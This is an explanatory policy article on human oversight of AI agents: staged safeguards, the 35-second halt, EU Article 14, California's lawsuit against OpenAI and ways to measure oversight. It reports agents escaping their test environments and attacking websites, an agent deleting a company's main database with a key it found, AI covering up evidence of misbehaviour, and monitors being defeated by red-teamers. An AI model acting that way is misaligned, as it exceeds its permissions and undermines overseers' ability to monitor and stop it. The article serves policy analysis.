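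OpenAI's latest safeguards depend more on a model's stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers research, use by the company's staff and public release. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

OpenAI also wants written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, though safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration. A safety case for the shop's agent might argue that it can't delete orders because its key doesn't allow deletions, and include the results of a test in which someone tried to delete one. Arguments about how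 the model will behave will usually be weaker, because a model's behaviour is harder to predict than a key's permissions.

During research, OpenAI trains its models without internet access. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, someone can order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

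An attack in July 2026 shows how much this would help. OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. That averages about one action every 12 seconds.

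| When someone orders a halt | Actions before the order | Actions in the next 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 49 | 3 |
| After 1 hour | 293 | 3 |
| After 1 day | 7,040 | 3 |
| After 2 days | 14,080 | 3 |

An instant halt, rather than one that took 35 seconds, would have prevented about three more actions, while noticing the attack an hour earlier would have prevented almost 300.

The central halt is still worth having, because nobody has to find and stop 700 agents one by one. But it can't recover data that an agent has already copied or stop an agent that does its damage in nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did. Any program that an agent has already started on someone else's computer may also keep running.

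How much the halt helps therefore depends mostly on monitoring. METR's *Updates* reports that one employee each from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had found weaknesses in parts of Anthropic's monitoring earlier in the year. METR also warns that AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

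### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Companies can change their own policies at any time. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit decisions and policing. The shop's agent would not normally count as high-risk while it edits the checkout page, but it probably would if the owner used it to rank job applicants.

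Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each of these things is harder to do when an agent chooses its own method.

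| What the overseer must be able to do | The difficulty with an open-ended task |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally | Without a set method, an unusual step may be either a fault or a good idea |
| Remain aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much | Knowing about this tendency doesn't restore the attention that people lose after many approvals |
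| Interpret the output correctly | The output includes hundreds of actions, and the agent's summary may leave some out |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | The agent may already have acted on it, perhaps irreversibly |
| Stop the system safely | Someone has to notice the problem first, and a half-finished job may be worse than either version |

The list suits a system that recommends something to a person who then decides. For example, a recruiter can ignore a bad ranking of applicants. But if an agent ranks the applicants, writes to the unsuccessful ones and closes the vacancy, the recruiter must undo the later steps to override the ranking. A provider could reduce this problem by making the agent stop before it contacts anyone, which would fit Article 14's requirement that oversight match the system's autonomy.

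Article 14 also doesn't cover many of the agents in this debate. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, and most testing before a product goes on the market. So a company's internal research agents could speed up AI progress or escape from a test, and no one would have had a duty under Article 14 to oversee them. Separate rules require developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk.

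The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. On either timetable, regulators have had little or no chance to apply Article 14 to an agent.

### California's lawsuit and the Manchester Compact

A government can also apply general laws after something has gone wrong. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and accused it of creating a public nuisance. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

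If the court accepts that second allegation, voluntary policies could have more legal force than the companies intended. This would give companies a stronger reason to keep their promises, but it would also discourage them from promising as much.

The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The maximum penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both defendants, and $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions. The case is about what the agents did and how well OpenAI guarded against it, so neither Bonta nor the court has to decide how autonomous they were.

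On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries would still have to agree on what counts as keeping control. A 35-second halt might be enough if a person has to be able to stop an AI system, but many companies would find it much harder to comply if people have to understand what the system is doing.

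### Tracking human involvement

A law requiring human involvement would need a way to measure it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects oversight. Companies could record how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time and what agents have permission to do. They could also count how often AI systems undermined the research process, and check past work for errors that human reviewers missed.

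The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets. Automation can affect both. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a day that need review, and people review 800 of them. The company then doubles its use of agents, which frees up researchers' time, and they review 1,200 changes out of 2,000. People are doing 50% more reviewing, but the number of unreviewed changes has risen from 200 to 800. A company that reported only the hours its staff spent on oversight would appear to have improved its oversight.

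Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for human employees. More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes. This uncertainty is a good reason to collect the data before setting a minimum level of human involvement. Companies may not want to publish the data, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

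OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Its own reports already include some useful figures, such as how often people step in. But a company that chooses what to measure can stop publishing a figure when it becomes embarrassing, so the figures would be more useful if every company had to report the same ones.

### Is autonomy the right trigger?

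One objection to rules based on autonomy is that the measurements come late. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the early warning threshold by July, but Anthropic did not announce that it had met the threshold until November. One of OpenAI's two signs of the "Critical" level requires several months of very fast progress, and by then the models that produced it would already be in use. Tests can also stop registering improvements. Benzinga (2026) reports that this happened to Anthropic's most concrete tests, which made the company less confident in its August assessment.

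A company can act earlier if it relies on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November. But forecasts are easier to dispute than test results, and a company under commercial pressure could use that uncertainty to justify waiting. METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence.

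A more basic objection is that the harm an agent can do depends on its access and on what is at stake. An agent that spends 20 hours rewriting product descriptions on a copy of the shop is highly autonomous but can do little damage. The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task when it found a key that let it delete the company's main database, and it did so. A rule triggered by long unsupervised work would cover the first agent but would probably have missed the second.

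Companies could also satisfy such a rule without supervising their agents any better. If the extra duties applied only when no person approved an agent's actions, a company could avoid them by paying someone to approve every action without checking it. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that such approval might achieve little.

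These objections make a strong case against using autonomy as the only trigger, but access and stakes aren't enough either. A capable agent can get around restrictions that would stop a weaker one, as the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal show. For most organisations that use agents, rules about access, irreversible actions and important decisions would be easier to apply and would prevent more harm. Capability thresholds make more sense for companies that train models, because they have to decide how strongly to contain a model before they know everything it can do.

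Another possible trigger is how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on limits that they may exceed only after showing adequate safeguards, and wants the first check to be about monitoring. A fast halt is useful only if someone notices the problem, and this check would address that weakness. OpenAI has not yet said what a company would have to do to pass. A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass the check and then be harder to monitor in ordinary use.
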